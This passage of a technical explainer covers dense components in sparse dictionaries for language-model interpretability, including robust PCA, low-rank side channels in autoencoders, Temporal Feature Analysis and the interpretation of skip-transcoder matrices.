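Instead of leaving the dense component in the error, a dictionary can include it explicitly. Statisticians have a well-known method for a similar problem, robust principal component analysis (robust PCA). It splits a table of data $M$ into a low-rank part $L$ and a sparse part $S$ by solving

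$$\min_{L,\,S}\; \lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda\lVert S\rVert_1 \qquad \text{subject to } M = L + S$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert L\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and penalising it favours a matrix with few independent directions. In a table with one row per token, $L$ would hold the part that lies along a few directions shared by all tokens, and $S$ would hold a few exceptional entries.

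Robust PCA looks for sparsity in the table's own coordinates, which for a language model have no special meaning. Dictionary learning with a dense term replaces those coordinates with learned directions. One version represents each activation as $x \approx Au + Bz$ and minimises

$$\lVert x - Au - Bz\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared penalty on $u$ shrinks every component by the same proportion, so it doesn't set small ones to zero. In the earlier example with a hundred weak parts of 0.8, an L1 penalty kept all their latents off and left a squared error of 64. If the same parts lay along perpendicular columns of $A$, a penalty of $\mu = 0.25$ would reproduce each part at 80% of its strength and leave a squared error of 2.56.

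In an autoencoder, $A$ must have few columns, because a full-rank linear path could copy the input exactly and leave nothing for the sparse latents to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues therefore suggested low-rank dense side channels for autoencoders. A transcoder avoids the copying problem because its target is a nonlinear function of its input.

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added a linear path beside BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The path had rank 24, about 1% of the model's dimensions, and reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, small sets of latents also became more useful for detecting particular properties and changing them selectively.

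The path mostly carried the main directions of variance and a few unusually large coordinates. Removing this component multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same space, multiplied it by only 2.8. The component also contained information about subject matter, since accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic fell from 98.7% to chance without it.

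The rise in loss may overstate how much information the component holds. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 12.5 nats. If the original loss was 2 nats, 7.5 times that would be 15, which is worse than uniform guessing. Removing such large signals probably makes later layers malfunction, as well as depriving them of information.

The sparse dictionary represented the same signal redundantly. When Deng and colleagues removed the 787 latents most aligned with the component, the loss rose to only 2.9 times its original value. This supports the view that dense latents split a real signal arbitrarily.

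But we learn little from it about dark matter, because ordinary autoencoders already reconstruct much of this signal with their dense latents. The path moves the signal out of the sparse code without necessarily reducing the error. A path of rank 24 also could not absorb a thinly spread component. If that component had equal variance along a thousand directions, the path would capture at most 2.4% of its variance.

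*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) defines the dense part as the part that the context predicts. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses learned attention to predict part of each activation from earlier activations in the same text. A sparse code then represents the rest, which is perpendicular to the predictable part. Like an autoencoder, the method decomposes activations and doesn't replace an MLP layer.

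They found that up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. The projection uses the current activation to decide how to combine the earlier ones, so this isn't quite the same as predicting 80% of the variance in advance. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, the space spanned by 500 random vectors would contain 22% of a random activation's variance. If the activations shared a few very strong directions, that figure would be higher.

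Lubana and colleagues also estimated that activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, while the usual sparsity penalties are based on the assumption that the number of latents needed doesn't depend on position. If the estimate is right, a dictionary with a fixed number of active latents should make larger errors at later positions, which agrees with the earlier observation that the first tokens of a passage are easier to reconstruct. Some dark matter may therefore be accumulated context that needs more latents than the sparsity limit allows, even if each piece of it is an ordinary feature.

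### A matrix that still needs interpreting

A latent comes with a list of texts on which it fires, and a dense path has no such list. We can break a skip matrix into separate channels with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each channel reads along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$. The decomposition makes the reading directions perpendicular to one another, and does the same for the writing directions. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, those features can't all be perpendicular, so the channels will generally mix them.

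The matrix can also change what the latents mean. Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(s, 0)$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of the input that is positive on 90% of tokens. Since

$$\max(s, 0) = s + \max(-s, 0)$$

a skip transcoder can put $s$ in the matrix and use a latent that fires on the other 10% of tokens. The output is identical and the code is much sparser, but the latent now fires exactly when the neuron is off. Someone who interpreted the latent without the matrix would misunderstand what the layer computes.

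In an attribution graph, skip paths can make a circuit look simpler by moving computation from nodes into edges. If we ignore attention and normalisation, the connection from an earlier latent with decoder direction $d$ to a later one with encoder direction $e$ becomes

$$e^\top (I + W_n)\cdots(I + W_1)\,d$$

where $W_1, \dots, W_n$ are the skip matrices of the layers in between. With ten such layers, this product expands into 1,024 routes, all hidden in a single edge. A graph with fewer latents may therefore contain just as much unexplained computation.

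One way to read the matrix is to use the dictionary's own latents. For each pair of an earlier and a later latent, $e^\top W_{\text{skip}}\,d$ gives the strength of their connection through one layer's path. With 16k latents on each side, each layer has 268 million of these strengths, and nothing in training pushes most of them toward zero.
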